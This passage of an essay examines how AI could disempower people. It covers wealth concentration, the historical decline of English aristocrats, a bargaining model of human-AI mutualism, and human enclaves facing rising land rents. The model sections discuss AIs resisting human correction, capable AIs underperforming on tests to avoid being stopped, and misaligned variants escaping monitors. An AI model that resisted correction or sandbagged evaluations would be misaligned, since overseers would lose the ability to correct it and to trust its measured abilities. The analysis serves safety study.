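But the rich save more and have access to better investments, so the gap could keep growing. Suppose the richest 1 percent start with 54 percent of all shares and their wealth grows by 7 percent a year, while everyone else's grows by 5 percent. After a century they own 89 percent, and after two centuries 98 percent. The arithmetic is the same as in the contest between people and AIs, but here AIs don't have to own anything. Trammell and Patel therefore expect the savers who end up with nearly everything to be people who were already rich.

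Ordinary investors may be unable to buy the most valuable assets. Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent by the time of the essay. In August 2025, Duvenaud gave the examples of Anthropic and xAI, which most people could not invest in directly. He thinks humanity could miss out on new wealth this way. But a commenter on Davidson's post pointed out that the restrictions on investing apply at least as much to AIs. They therefore favour the people with access over everyone else, including AIs.

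Most people also own the wrong kind of wealth to benefit much from automation. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, usually a home, and Trammell and Patel expect a cheap house to gain little value. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up with rich ones, which is to combine imported machines with plentiful labour. Countries' incomes would then stay roughly in proportion to the capital they started with.

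These predictions describe an economy in which labour's share of income has nearly vanished. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that it could fall part of the way and stop. Capital's share might rise to 60 or 70 percent, but capital would keep outgrowing wages only if its return stayed high enough forever to reward savers and replace obsolete machines. Rapid progress in AI makes machines obsolete sooner. Most people would then still have wages, and heavy taxes on capital could lower those wages by discouraging investment.

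The problem can arise before full automation. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, argues that the AI boom is already likely to lower labour's share in the United States, and that this strengthens a small, very wealthy class because capital ownership is so uneven. However, the past measured rise in capital's share is weaker evidence about automation than it looks. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites research which found that housing and higher markups explain much of it.

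Zvi objects that this debate assumes people will still hold the capital and property rights will last. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth even if others owned galaxies, but he acknowledges that great wealth soon becomes power.

### Giving everyone a share

Growiec and colleagues compare two policies that could provide everyone with an income, a tax on capital and a direct stake in it. If a government taxed capital income at nearly 100 percent and divided the revenue equally, incomes would become almost equal, but a few people would still own the machines and would have reasons to hide their capital and lobby for smaller payments. Under universal basic capital, everyone receives a right to part of the income from capital, and that income grows as capital does. A tax on AI software or the tokens it produces would help only for a while, since most income would eventually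 go to hardware.

People must not be able to sell or accumulate these stakes, or ownership would become concentrated again. Davidson suggests a similar scheme in which governments would give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. People would then have an income without yearly redistribution, though the state would still have to enforce the rules.

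People with a right to a company's income but no vote would have no say in what the company does. Even with a vote, they might have little say if millions of small owners had to rely on the same managers. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) warns that AI may make it most profitable to pool capital and let a few people or AIs control it. Broad ownership could then keep incomes equal while a few managers made the important decisions.

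Any of these schemes also needs a government with power over the capital. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make this harder, because robot factories can be built anywhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. Having twice as much there as in the other country takes around a decade at a return of 5 percent, but a year at 100 percent. A global tax would prevent this, but a country that attracted enough capital by staying out could outgrow the rest of the world and become too powerful to punish.

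Trammell and Patel see widely held capital as a way to spread power as well as income. If spreading power doesn't matter, they argue, the state might as well own everything, invest efficiently at large scale and divide the proceeds equally. People would then have no part in decisions about production, and their influence would depend on whether they still controlled the state.

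## English landowners and monarchs after industrialization

Duvenaud illustrates his worry about owners who neither produce nor decide with two historical examples. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he points out that English aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs, yet largely missed out on the enormous new wealth. As far as he understands, they ended up a little poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer. He adds that English kings once owned everything and had absolute power but became figureheads.

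If this is right, it weakens Davidson's argument that people will keep their influence because they own the capital. The aristocrats were owners too, and they had far more political experience than most shareholders. But Duvenaud offers the comparison loosely. He told Wiblin that he is an amateur in these subjects and hopes historians and economists will be provoked into doing better.

### The shrinking importance of farmland

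Other forms of wealth did overtake farmland. *Capital is Back* (Piketty and Zucman, 2013) estimates that around 1700 the farmland of Britain and France was worth four to five years of national income. Total British wealth was about six and a half to seven years of national income, so farmland made up roughly two thirds of it. Total wealth stayed near that level until the First World War, but its composition changed. By 1910 Britain's net foreign investments were worth almost two years of national income, and today farmland is worth almost nothing compared with housing, offices and machines. A family that kept its farmland and bought nothing else would have owned a shrinking share of the nation's wealth.

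For about a century, this decline was only relative. Land remained a good investment in the first phase of industrialization, according to the historian Eric Evans. Farming was very profitable during the wars with France between 1793 and 1815, and the owners of the largest estates, of 10,000 acres or more, gained land while smaller landowners lost it. The growing industrial towns also needed food. In the mid-nineteenth century, a few thousand families still owned more than half of Britain's cultivated land, according to the Macmillan textbook chapter *The British Aristocracy*.

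In the late 1870s, after railways had reached the North American prairies, cheap wheat arrived in Britain just as harvests failed and disease struck livestock. Over the next twenty years some landowners lost half their farm income, and by the early twentieth century the price of English farmland had fallen by almost two thirds. According to a review in The New York Review of Books of David Cannadine's history of the aristocracy, this collapse ended the landowners' power.

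### Whether aristocrats became poorer

The agricultural depression damaged aristocratic fortunes less than one would expect. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) covers every hereditary peer (a person with an inherited title such as duke or baron) with a probate record, which gives the value of what someone leaves at death. The peers' average wealth did not fall during the depression, either in absolute terms or relative to the rest of the country. It declined seriously only with the Second World War.

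The same research team gives rounder figures in The Conversation. In today's money, peers' average wealth peaked at over £20 million in the first decades of the twentieth century, fell to about £5 million after the Second World War, and recovered to nearly £15 million in the decade after the 2008 financial crisis.

By these figures, recent peers are about a quarter poorer than those at the peak, so Duvenaud's "a little bit poorer" looks about right. They may not be poorer than Victorian peers, though, because *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* finds that peers' wealth has returned to Victorian levels in real terms. The records start in 1858, so they don't allow a direct comparison with aristocrats before industrialization.

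Probate records also omit wealth in trusts, which rich families used increasingly as taxes rose. Neil Cummins, an economist the paper cites, attributes 20 to 32 percent of the measured decline in the richest Britons' wealth up to 1992 to such hidden wealth. Averages, however, can overstate the typical peer's wealth, because a few enormous fortunes pull them up, and the recent recovery mainly reached the richest peers.

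The relative decline is much clearer. British output per person has grown between four- and fivefold since 1913. To keep pace, the average peer's wealth would have had to rise from £20 million to at least £80 million, and the actual figure of £15 million is less than a fifth of that. Yet the average peer has stayed in the richest 1 percent throughout. This was possible because the top 1 percent's share of British wealth also fell, from about 70 percent around 1900 to less than 20 percent by the early 1980s.

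The timing suggests that politics hurt landowners more than industrialization did. Parliament raised the top rate of tax on inherited estates from 8 percent in 1894 to 40 percent after the First World War and 80 percent by 1950. Families who received titles after making money in business were at first much richer than the old landed peers, but that gap disappeared over time. British national wealth fell steeply relative to income between 1910 and 1950. Piketty and Zucman attribute only 4 percent of that fall to war damage, 46 percent to low saving, and the rest to falling asset prices and losses abroad. They argue that government policies against capital did much to keep asset prices low.

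So the aristocrats' large absolute losses came more than a century after industrialization began, and industrialists shared them. Economic growth had made landowners less important without making them poor.

### Votes and the Lords' veto

Landowners' control of Parliament rested on a small electorate that voted in public. According to *How many people could vote in the UK after the 1832 Reform Act?* (Spychal, 2026), about 15 percent of adult men could vote in 1847. No women could, so the electorate was about 4 percent of the population. Most voters qualified through property.

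Parliament widened the franchise in 1867 and 1884, though LSE's *History of General Elections* estimates that about 40 percent of men still had no vote in 1885. By December 1918 the register listed 21.4 million people, 8.5 million of them women, according to *Electoral Register Timescales*. In 1928 women gained the vote on the same terms as men. UK Parliament's chronology also lists the secret ballot, introduced in 1872, and an 1883 law that effectively ended serious electoral corruption. The secret ballot stopped landlords from checking how their tenants voted.

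The effect on the House of Commons took time. According to The New York Review of Books, 394 of the 652 members still came from the nobility or gentry in 1880. Between the world wars, barely a tenth came from landed families. Landowners dominated the parliaments that passed most of the early reforms, so they gave up much of this power themselves, though they did so after decades of mass protest.

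Landowners still had the House of Lords, which could block any law. In the early twentieth century, its 602 members included 479 Conservatives and allied Liberal Unionists, but only 88 Liberals (Paul Evans, *Two Houses go to war*, 2024). For most of the time since 1832, the Lords had used their veto sparingly. After the Liberals won a landslide in 1906, the Lords rejected one government bill after another, and in 1909 they rejected the budget, which included new taxes on land. Rejecting the budget broke a convention, at least 250 years old, that the Lords did not interfere with financial measures passed by the Commons.

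The Liberals called an election in January 1910 and stayed in office with the support of Labour and the Irish parties. They then threatened to have the King appoint enough Liberal peers to outvote the Conservatives in the House of Lords. After a second election that December changed almost nothing, the Lords gave in and passed the Parliament Act of 1911 by 131 votes to 114. The Lords could then delay a tax or spending bill for only a month and most other bills for about two years. A second Act in 1949 cut the longer delay to one year, according to the Institute for Government.

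The hereditary peers themselves stayed in the House of Lords much longer. The government removed most of them in 1999 but let 92 remain. In March 2026 the House of Lords Library counted 85, whose right to sit ended on April 29. Of these, 29 received life peerages, so they can still sit but can't pass their seats to their children. Unlike their grandfathers, they needed a government decision to keep a seat.

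The landowners lost their wealth and power in roughly the order that gradual disempowerment would predict. Their share of the economy shrank first, then their hold on Parliament weakened, and they lost much of their money only after that, partly through taxes they could no longer block. This supports Kulveit's worry about owners who depend on the state to protect their property, but it is far from proof. Two world wars came in between, and rich people who had never sat in the Lords paid the same taxes.

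### The King's unused powers

English monarchs lost most of their authority before industrialization, so they are a poor example of a group that missed out on a new source of wealth. The Bill of Rights of 1689 barred them from raising taxes without Parliament's consent, and no monarch has refused to sign a bill into law since Queen Anne in 1708.

The monarchy is a better example of how long formal powers can outlast their use. The 2026 Act that removed the last hereditary peers opens, like other Acts, by stating that the King enacts it with the advice and consent of both Houses. Telemundo Nebraska's *Lords a-leaving*, a news report written while the bill awaited the King's approval, called that approval "a formality".

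Even an important power may do little for the person who formally holds it. The King's right to create peers settled the dispute of 1911, but the prime minister was the one who wanted to use it. According to Paul Evans, George V apparently insisted on the second election before he would agree. That gave him some influence over the timing but very little over the outcome.

The Lords' experience suggests why the royal powers have survived. The Lords kept their veto while they mostly refrained from using it, and lost it less than two years after they used it against a budget. A monarch who refused to sign an important law would probably provoke the same reaction. People with a formal right to overrule AI could be in a similar position, able to keep the right as long as they never use it on anything important.

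### Landowners in the industrial economy

Duvenaud's claim that aristocrats mostly took no part in the new wealth is the weakest part of the comparison. English law gave landowners the coal under their fields, so many collected royalties from mines that other people ran. Some were industrial pioneers. In 1761 the Duke of Bridgewater opened a canal to carry coal from his own mines towards Manchester. Others owned land where cities grew, including the Dukes of Westminster and Bedford, who suffered relatively little in the farming crisis.

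The article in The Conversation points out that peers' wealth did not rise and fall with the price of land. This suggests that many had invested in assets other than land before farming collapsed, although probate totals don't show what they owned. According to the historian John Beckett, in 1980 about half of large landowners still held all or much of the core estate their family had owned a century earlier.

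The average peer has stayed in the top 1 percent for a long time, which is harder for a hereditary group than for "the rich" in general. When an ordinary rich family loses its money, another family replaces it in the top 1 percent, but a bankrupt earl keeps his title and lowers the average for peers.

Some of this resilience came from new members, however. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth* finds that new titles for wealthy businessmen masked a decline in wealth among peers between the wars. The aristocracy as a group therefore did better than many of its pre-industrial families. Using it as a precedent for human owners requires distinguishing the group from those families, because humanity can't raise its average wealth by adding rich AIs as members.

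### Where the comparison fails

The reforms that took power from a few thousand landed families gave the vote to more than 20 million people by 1918. In an AI economy, the owners might lose power without any other group of people gaining it.

The new voters wanted power and organized to get it. AIs may never ask for a vote or a share of the property, particularly if their developers succeed in building them not to want either. For the comparison to hold, AIs would have to make such demands, or people would have to make them on the AIs' behalf. Otherwise, human owners could lose their influence only in some other way, for example if a small group of other people took it.

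If AIs became the new elite, people would be in a worse position than the landowners were, because landowners could join the people replacing them. An essay on Jean O'Grady's website describes how newly rich families sent their sons to school with the sons of peers, became magistrates and paid for coats of arms. In Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby*, the grandson of a marquess befriends a manufacturer's son at Eton and marries the friend's sister. The children of such a marriage could inherit from both sides. Aristocrats could also join the elected house of Parliament. A 1963 law let peers give up their titles, and Alec Douglas-Home gave up an earldom to sit in the Commons as prime minister. People can't become AIs, and AIs have no obvious reason to want titles or to marry into human families.

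The old and new elites also lived under the same law and spoke the same language. A factory owner who helped abolish a duke's property rights would have put his own factory at risk. Assadi expects AIs to respect human property for a similar reason, but that reason holds only if they rely on the same property law as people. A duke who disliked a bill could read it, follow the debate and argue against it in the newspapers. People may not be able to follow the decisions of an AI-run economy well enough to object in time.

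The aristocrats had the same physical needs as the new voters, so they did not have to persuade those voters that people need clean water. Sewers, vaccines and cleaner air helped protect both groups from illness. AIs need chips and electricity, so whatever they build for themselves may be of no use to the people who used to be in charge.

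## People whose cooperation AI still needs

People mine the quartz that goes into AI chips, run the factories that make the chips and repair the power lines that feed them. They could stop, which gives them influence that doesn't come from property or votes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence keeps firms and governments from neglecting people. Even a totalitarian state needs human soldiers and police, who can refuse an order.

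In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Aydin Mohseni examines how long AI's need for human cooperation could protect people. Mutualism is a biological term for a relationship between two species that benefits both. Mohseni models humanity and AI as bargaining over the world's resources. In the model, people stay as well off as they were before AI only while they have leverage, which means they can withhold something the AI needs or harm its interests. Without leverage, their welfare depends on how much the AI cares about them.

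### Bargains that leave one side worse off

Suppose a fisher earns 40 a day alone. A company arrives that could earn 40 without her, but together they could earn 100. Cooperation adds 20, and if they split the gain equally, each earns 50. Now suppose the company could also spoil her fishing grounds and leave her with 10. Without a deal, the two would then earn 50 in total, so cooperation adds 50, and an equal split of that gain gives her 10 + 25 = 35. She accepts because 35 is better than 10, even though she earned 40 before the company came.

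Bargaining guarantees people only what economists call their disagreement point, which is what they get if talks fail. This may be well below the welfare they had before AI existed. In the model, people lose a fraction δ of that earlier welfare if talks fail. The loss could come from war, but it could also come from an AI outbidding people for land and energy.

### When both sides can gain

People receive a share x of all resources and the AI keeps the rest. Human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI raises s, so people can match their old welfare with a share of only 1/s, since sx is then 1 again.

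The AI produces κ per unit of resources as long as people receive at least m, the minimum share that sustains human labour, infrastructure and institutions. If they receive less, the AI produces only a fraction θ of κ. So θ measures the AI's independence from people, from 0 if it can produce nothing without them to 1 if it doesn't need them.

Take an AI that cares only about its own output. With all the resources and no human help, it produces κθ. If it gives people a share x that is at least m, it produces κ(1 − x). It gains from the exchange only if x is less than 1 − θ, while people gain only if x is more than 1/s. A share that benefits both sides therefore exists only if

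θ < 1 − max(m, 1/s).

κ does not appear in this condition, because it multiplies the AI's output with and without people equally. An AI could become a million times more capable and still have reason to pay people, provided that it still needed them.

The following table sets m at 5 percent.

| Productivity s | Share that restores pre-AI welfare | Both can gain while θ is below | Welfare on a 5% share (pre-AI = 100) |
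|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 0.67 | 22 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.90 | 62 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.95 | 157 |

In the last row, people control only 5 percent of the world's resources but are 57 percent better off than when they had all of them. The relationship counts as mutualism because Mohseni's test measures welfare, so people can pass it while suffering severe relative disempowerment.

The small shares depend on a welfare function that can never rise above 1, so people soon run out of uses for more resources. Mohseni varies the function's shape as a robustness check. At the opposite extreme, where welfare rises in direct proportion to the share, people need 63 percent of all resources to match their old welfare. Someone who values influence over the economy, and not just what their income buys, may be closer to that extreme. The model also takes s as given, so the AI can't threaten to withhold the technology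 that makes a small share go so far.

The condition also applies to Noah Smith's argument that people will still have jobs. Comparative advantage implies that people add something to production, so θ is below 1, but what they add must also be worth more than the share they need.

### Paid only enough to stay useful

Even when a deal could benefit both sides, they may reach a different one. The result also depends on bargaining power, which in the model stands for advantages such as patience, speed and the ability to commit. If the AI has nearly all of it, people get no more than their disagreement point or the welfare that m provides, whichever is higher. This can leave them worse off than before AI even if the AI can't produce anything without them.

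Mohseni traces an illustrative path along which AI becomes more capable, more independent, better at bargaining and more able to hurt people, with s fixed at 3 and m at 5 percent. People fall below their pre-AI welfare when θ is only about 0.34, even though the AI would still lose about two thirds of its output without them. Deals that benefit both sides remain possible until θ reaches 0.67.

Late on the path, people receive only the 5 percent of the AI's resources that keeps them working, which gives them 22 percent of their old welfare. They accept this share because they would have even less if talks failed. The AI provides it because their help is worth more to it than the share. Once θ passes 0.95, their help is worth less, and the AI stops providing the share. By the path's figures, people then have about 9 percent of their old welfare, and 5 percent by the end.

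If s were 100, people would be comfortable during the same stage, since a 5 percent share would provide more than they had before AI. The stage would still end at the same point, and people would lose more when it did.

### When AIs compete for people

People would get more if several AIs bid for their help. Suppose people can work with only one AI. The winning AI produces κ(1 − x) and each losing AI produces κθ, so the AIs raise their offers until x reaches 1 − θ, where winning is no better than losing. People then get 80 percent of all resources if θ is 0.2, but only 5 percent if θ is 0.95. If m is 5 percent, no AI makes an offer when θ is above 0.95.

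Adding more AIs doesn't raise this limit. Competition gives people the full value of their help, but that value disappears as AI becomes independent. AIs that are copies of one model, or that belong to one developer, might also bargain as a single party instead of competing.

People may gain from a different kind of competition, in which AIs compete to influence their decisions. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who consults several AIs, each of which favors a particular company's drugs. If every relevant company has an AI in the market, these biases cancel out on average. The paper proves, under several sets of assumptions, that the doctor can then do about as well as with a perfectly aligned AI. In tests on ethical judgments, film ratings and opinion surveys, a weighted mix of language models came closer to the target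 preferences than any single model.

This works only if the biases differ enough to offset one another. If every AI were biased toward having people hand more resources to AI, no weighted average would remove that bias. The AIs in the example also need the doctor's approval, because she still chooses the treatment. If they could treat patients without her, they would have no reason to compete for it.

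### Threats that shrink as AI grows

An AI that doesn't need people might still leave them resources to avoid a damaging conflict. If talks failed, the AI would lose some output, which we write as a fraction γ of the most it could produce. An AI that doesn't care about people will accept human shares of up to 1 − θ + γ. Even if the AI is fully independent, people can match their old welfare if γ is greater than 1/s. If s is 10, they would need to be able to destroy more than a tenth of the AI's potential output.

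A threat of fixed size becomes less effective as AI grows. Damage worth 20 units is 20 percent of the output of an AI that can produce 100 units, but only 0.2 percent for one that can produce 10,000. That wouldn't protect people even with s at 100. Mohseni doesn't count a relationship based only on threats as mutualism, because the AI would do better without people. It would also have a reason to look for ways to disarm them.

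The example of oil states suggests that people's ability to threaten a government's power can matter a great deal when the government doesn't need their work. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that powerful organizations care about ordinary people because people bring in money or affect their hold on power. A government that lives on oil can disregard the money people bring in. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, describe a large body of research linking oil to autocracy, weak bureaucracies and civil conflict.

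Yet oil states differ widely. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000, and the same autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers' policies reflect the threats they see to their hold on power.

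If they are right, people can do well under a government that doesn't need them economically, as long as it has reason to fear them. AI could remove that reason too. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI-run security forces will be able to predict unrest and suppress it before it puts any pressure on the state.

### How much an AI would have to care

An AI may leave resources to people because it values their welfare. Mohseni calls the weight it puts on human welfare, compared with its own goal, its alignment, α. An α of 0 means that it doesn't care about people at all, and an α of 1 means that it cares about nothing else. If the AI is fully independent and has all the bargaining power, people stay above their old welfare only if

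α > κ / (κ + s/e),

where e is about 2.72. With s at 10, the required alignment is 0.21 when κ is 1, 0.96 when κ is 100 and 0.9996 when κ is 10,000. A more capable AI can do more with each unit of resources, so leaving one to people costs it more of its own goal. The exact numbers depend on the units in which one measures the two payoffs, but the requirement approaches 1 in any fixed units.

One objection is that growth would make supporting people take such a small share of resources that even an AI that cared about them only slightly would do it. Mohseni partly agrees. If s always equals κ, for example, the required alignment stays at 0.73 however capable the AI becomes. Near-perfect alignment is necessary only if the AI's use for resources keeps growing faster than the value people get from them, which Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. Mohseni defends this premise by arguing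 that people will always need some land, food and energy, but an AI with an open-ended goal could use any amount of them.

Dropping the premise that the value of goals grows with capability makes a large difference to how much alignment is required. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters, both with and without the premise. Where AI was highly independent, strong in bargaining and dangerous in conflict, the median required alignment was 0.98 with the premise and 0.51 without it.

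Training might also give an AI concern for something easier to measure than welfare, such as reported satisfaction. If only half of what it cares about in people is their actual welfare, an apparent alignment of 0.9 has the same effect on the bargain as an alignment of 0.82.

Most of the model leaves influence out of human welfare, but one extension includes it. People there also value control, meaning the ability to correct the AI, and no amount of consumption can make up for losing all of it. The AI has a goal of limited value and resists correction because correction would interfere with that goal. With all the bargaining power, it lets people keep control only if

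α ≥ ρg / (ρg + c),

where ρ is the chance that people use their control to correct the AI, g is the value of the AI's goal, up to a maximum of 1, and c is the weight people put on control. With g at 1 and c at 0.2, the AI needs an alignment of 0.33 if ρ is 0.1, but 0.71 if ρ is 0.5. So an AI with modest goodwill might accept oversight that people hardly ever use and resist oversight that works. The King of England's unused veto has survived on similar terms.

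### AIs that keep more for themselves

An AI that gives resources to people has fewer left to expand with. Suppose AI variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep, and an aligned variant gives people 10 percent of its resources. A misaligned variant gives them nothing, but monitors catch it half the time and take half its resources, so it loses 25 percent on average. Aligned variants then grow faster. If the monitors catch only 15 percent of cases, the average loss is 7.5 percent, and misaligned variants grow faster and eventually hold most of the resources.

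Monitoring is more fragile if the monitors belong to the AI population they watch, because fewer of them do their job as misaligned variants spread. If the detection rate starts at one half, misaligned variants die out if they make up less than 60 percent of the population and take over if they make up more. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

In a simulation of the illustrative path, four fifths of the AIs began with an alignment of at least 0.99. Average human welfare fell below its pre-AI level three quarters of the way along the path without selection, and 29 percent of the way along with fast selection.

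One very generous AI among many would not solve the problem. Each AI that cares about people would rather let another one support them, and an AI that supports people grows more slowly than one that doesn't. Mohseni proves that if even one AI with resources falls short of the required alignment, the human share eventually drops to or below the level that just restores pre-AI welfare.

These results assume that growth depends on the resources an AI keeps. Developers and customers also decide which AIs spread, and Mohseni counts their retiring or abandoning a misaligned AI as a sanction. Such decisions could favor aligned AIs as long as people keep making these decisions and can tell which AIs are aligned.

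### Which people keep leverage

The results so far treat humanity as one party, but AI may depend on some people much more than on others. If several identical groups can supply what it needs, they undercut one another until each gets only its disagreement point, however badly the AI needs the input. To get more, a group has to control something the AI can't get elsewhere, or the suppliers have to act together.

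In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls the computing that AI depends on. This elite stays above its old welfare even with no AI alignment until θ passes 0.92. To stay above their old welfare, everyone else needs an alignment of 0.81 when θ is 0.5 and 0.96 when θ is 0.9. The two groups differ because Mohseni assumes that the majority has less bargaining power and would suffer more in a conflict. If the majority matched the elite in both respects, it would need no alignment at a θ of 0.5.

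Some proposals would govern AI by controlling chips and data centers. This would preserve leverage over AI, but only for the people who have the chips. Everyone else would depend on how those people treated them. A country could therefore keep AI firmly under human control while most of its citizens lost their influence.

### Stopping while people still can

While AI still depends on people, they can refuse to build a more independent successor. In the model, they stop development if they expect the next bargain to be worse than the present one. Both sides may lose, because the successor could have produced enough to make everyone better off. The AI could promise people a good share to persuade them to continue, but it may have no reason to keep that promise once it no longer needs them.

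A numerical example compares many possible successors to the present AI, which differ in independence and bargaining power. Without alignment, people stop development at a loss to both sides in 65 percent of the cases. With an alignment of 0.8, this rises to 86 percent, because the present AI treats people better and they have more to lose. It falls to 43 percent at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998. Mohseni recommends building mechanisms that bind AI to future terms while people can still stop it, since any later mechanism would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

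To use this power well, people also have to know how capable an AI is. If they would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to perform badly on tests, even if it is aligned. Mohseni proves that when highly capable AIs are fairly rare and lose little by hiding their ability, all of them hide it. Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that conflict between people and AI is especially likely because AI's abilities are hard to measure and binding promises are hard to make.

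### Objections from biology and law

Very unequal partners in biology can stay together, as cells and their mitochondria do, but Mohseni argues that the stronger partner usually still needs the weaker one. *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism, lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to perform one of their essential functions. In other cases, the stronger partner controls the weaker one's reproduction, as people do with livestock. Humanity might last a long time under that kind of control, but it would have lost its influence.

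AI might also leave people alone. Mohseni accepts that if AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from people, they would keep what they had before AI, although the relationship between people and AI would no longer be mutualism. In the model, people lose out only if AI wants resources they have, which it would if its goals were insatiable.

Another objection is that AI will remain a tool with no goals of its own. In that case, the other party in the bargain is whoever controls the tool, and α measures how much those people care about everyone else. Salib and Goldstein (2026) add that if rival groups of people each aligned an AI with their own interests, the AIs would be in conflict too.

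Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs contract and property rights relies on trade, and Mohseni objects that the gains from trade vanish as AI stops needing people. Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans", so the disagreement is mainly about how long their proposal would work. Laws could still protect people after that, but someone would have to enforce them, and if the enforcer were an AI, people would depend on its alignment instead.

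### Whether AI will stop needing people

Mohseni's conclusion depends on assumptions that the model doesn't prove. The most important is that AI's independence grows with its capability. Mohseni also assumes that AI's bargaining power and the harm it can do to people grow, while the harm people can do to it shrinks relative to its output. If new tasks that only people can do keep appearing, θ might never reach 1, and exchange could keep benefiting both sides.

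In a post on self-sufficient AI, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, describes a fully independent AI population as one that could maintain its power plants, mine materials, make new chips and keep multiplying if everyone suddenly died. Cotra notes that this depends on deployment as well as ability, since people might still run the power plants even if an AI could. Keeping people in such jobs would therefore hold θ down, though Cotra expects companies to automate them quickly.

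Cotra observes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that output in every major sector has always depended entirely on people. Even in farming, despite all its machines, output would fall by 100 percent if people stopped working. In 2026 she thought that AI research might soon become the first exception, or already be one, with chip and power production following later. Eventually output might even rise if people left, which the model excludes because θ can't exceed 1.

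Forecasts of when AI will stop needing people differ by decades. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation published by the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. He expects robots to do 95 to 99 percent of the work in many jobs, with people on hand to do the rest wherever there are mines, cables and machines. Much practical knowledge, such as the settings of a particular machine in a Taiwanese chip factory, also isn't in any textbook.

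Cotra guesses that AI currently needs tens of millions of people, and proposes tracking how that number falls. Mohseni also recommends monitoring AI's dependence on people as well as its capability. A few engineers whom nobody can replace would have more leverage than millions of interchangeable workers. But Cotra points out that once AI needs a few thousand people or fewer, it might be able to coerce them or find enough willing defectors.

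Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society well before it was fully self-sufficient, by making all the major decisions and directing people through cameras and earpieces. He hopes people would refuse to live like that. They could bring such a society to a halt, but only if enough of them refused together, since the AI could otherwise find someone else to direct.

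## Separate human communities and competition for land and energy

Once AI can operate without human help, people gain nothing by threatening to stop work, but they may still be able to live apart. They could keep some land, buy what they need from machines and otherwise ignore the outside economy. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud expects such an enclave to be pleasant for a long time. Almost all goods and services would be cheaper than today, and many would be better. People would have little say over the machine economy, but nobody would have much reason to take anything more from them.

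In Duvenaud's scenario, problems begin once the machine economy has doubled often enough to run short of a basic resource, perhaps land or power. He imagines a commune of 10 or 100 people living in luxury on one acre. The government or others in the economy come to see this as "criminally decadent", because the same land, energy and sunlight could run millions of virtual beings who seem more deserving.

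The commune can be in trouble even if moral opinion doesn't change. As machines become able to produce more on each acre, leaving an acre to people means giving up more output. If the commune rents its land, its rent will rise.

### When rent grows faster than income

Suppose a community earns 100 a year and spends 10 of it on rent. Its income grows by 3 percent a year, but rent grows by 8 percent because machine companies want the land too. After t years,

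rent / income = 0.10 × (1.08/1.03)^t.

Rent takes the whole income when t = ln 10 / ln(1.08/1.03), which is about 49 years.

| Year | Income | Rent | Left after rent | Rent as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| 20 | 181 | 47 | 134 | 26% |
| 28 | 229 | 86 | 143 | 38% |
| 40 | 326 | 217 | 109 | 67% |
| 48 | 413 | 402 | 11 | 97% |

The community's income after rent rises for 28 years and then falls. In year 42 it is still slightly higher than at the start, but by year 49 the community can't pay the rent. The community goes from relative to absolute disempowerment even though its income before rent never falls and nobody breaks a contract.

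The result depends heavily on the growth rates. If rent grew by 4 percent a year, it would take about 238 years to absorb all income. With the original growth rates, moving to half as much land would delay that point by about 15 years. Rent also can't grow faster than the whole economy forever, so the example requires a machine economy that keeps growing quickly. If growth stalled and rent stopped rising after 25 years, rent would peak at about a third of the community's income.

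In *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, Song (2026) uses a model of machine-made goods and a scarce good such as land to show that automation doesn't always raise rents. People own a basic resource, which they can consume directly or turn into machine-made goods. If they value land and direct consumption equally, total rent equals M − qX, where M is the supply of the basic resource and qX is the amount that goes into machine-made goods. If M is 100 and automation cuts qX from 50 to 10, rent rises from 50 to 90. But if people respond to lower prices by buying so many more machine-made goods that qX grows to 80, rent falls to 20.

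In Song's model, only consumers want land. An AI economy would also need it for solar panels, mines and data centers, so rents could rise even if consumers spent more on machine-made goods.

### Communities that own their land

Rising rents can't force a community off land it owns. In Song's model, how much land people use depends on their purchasing power and how much land they own. Suppose everyone buys machine-made goods and then spends half of what they have left on the use of land. A community with 1 percent of all purchasing power and no land can afford to rent 0.5 percent of the land. If it also owns 20 percent of the land, it uses 10.5 percent and leases out the other 9.5 percent.

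Owners may therefore choose to give up land because they value the rent more than the space. By year 49 of the earlier example, a community that owned its land could earn more by leasing it out than from everything else it did, and some members would probably want to sell. If one household in ten sold its land in each generation, fewer than half would remain after seven generations. The community could ban sales, but it would need courts willing to enforce the ban.

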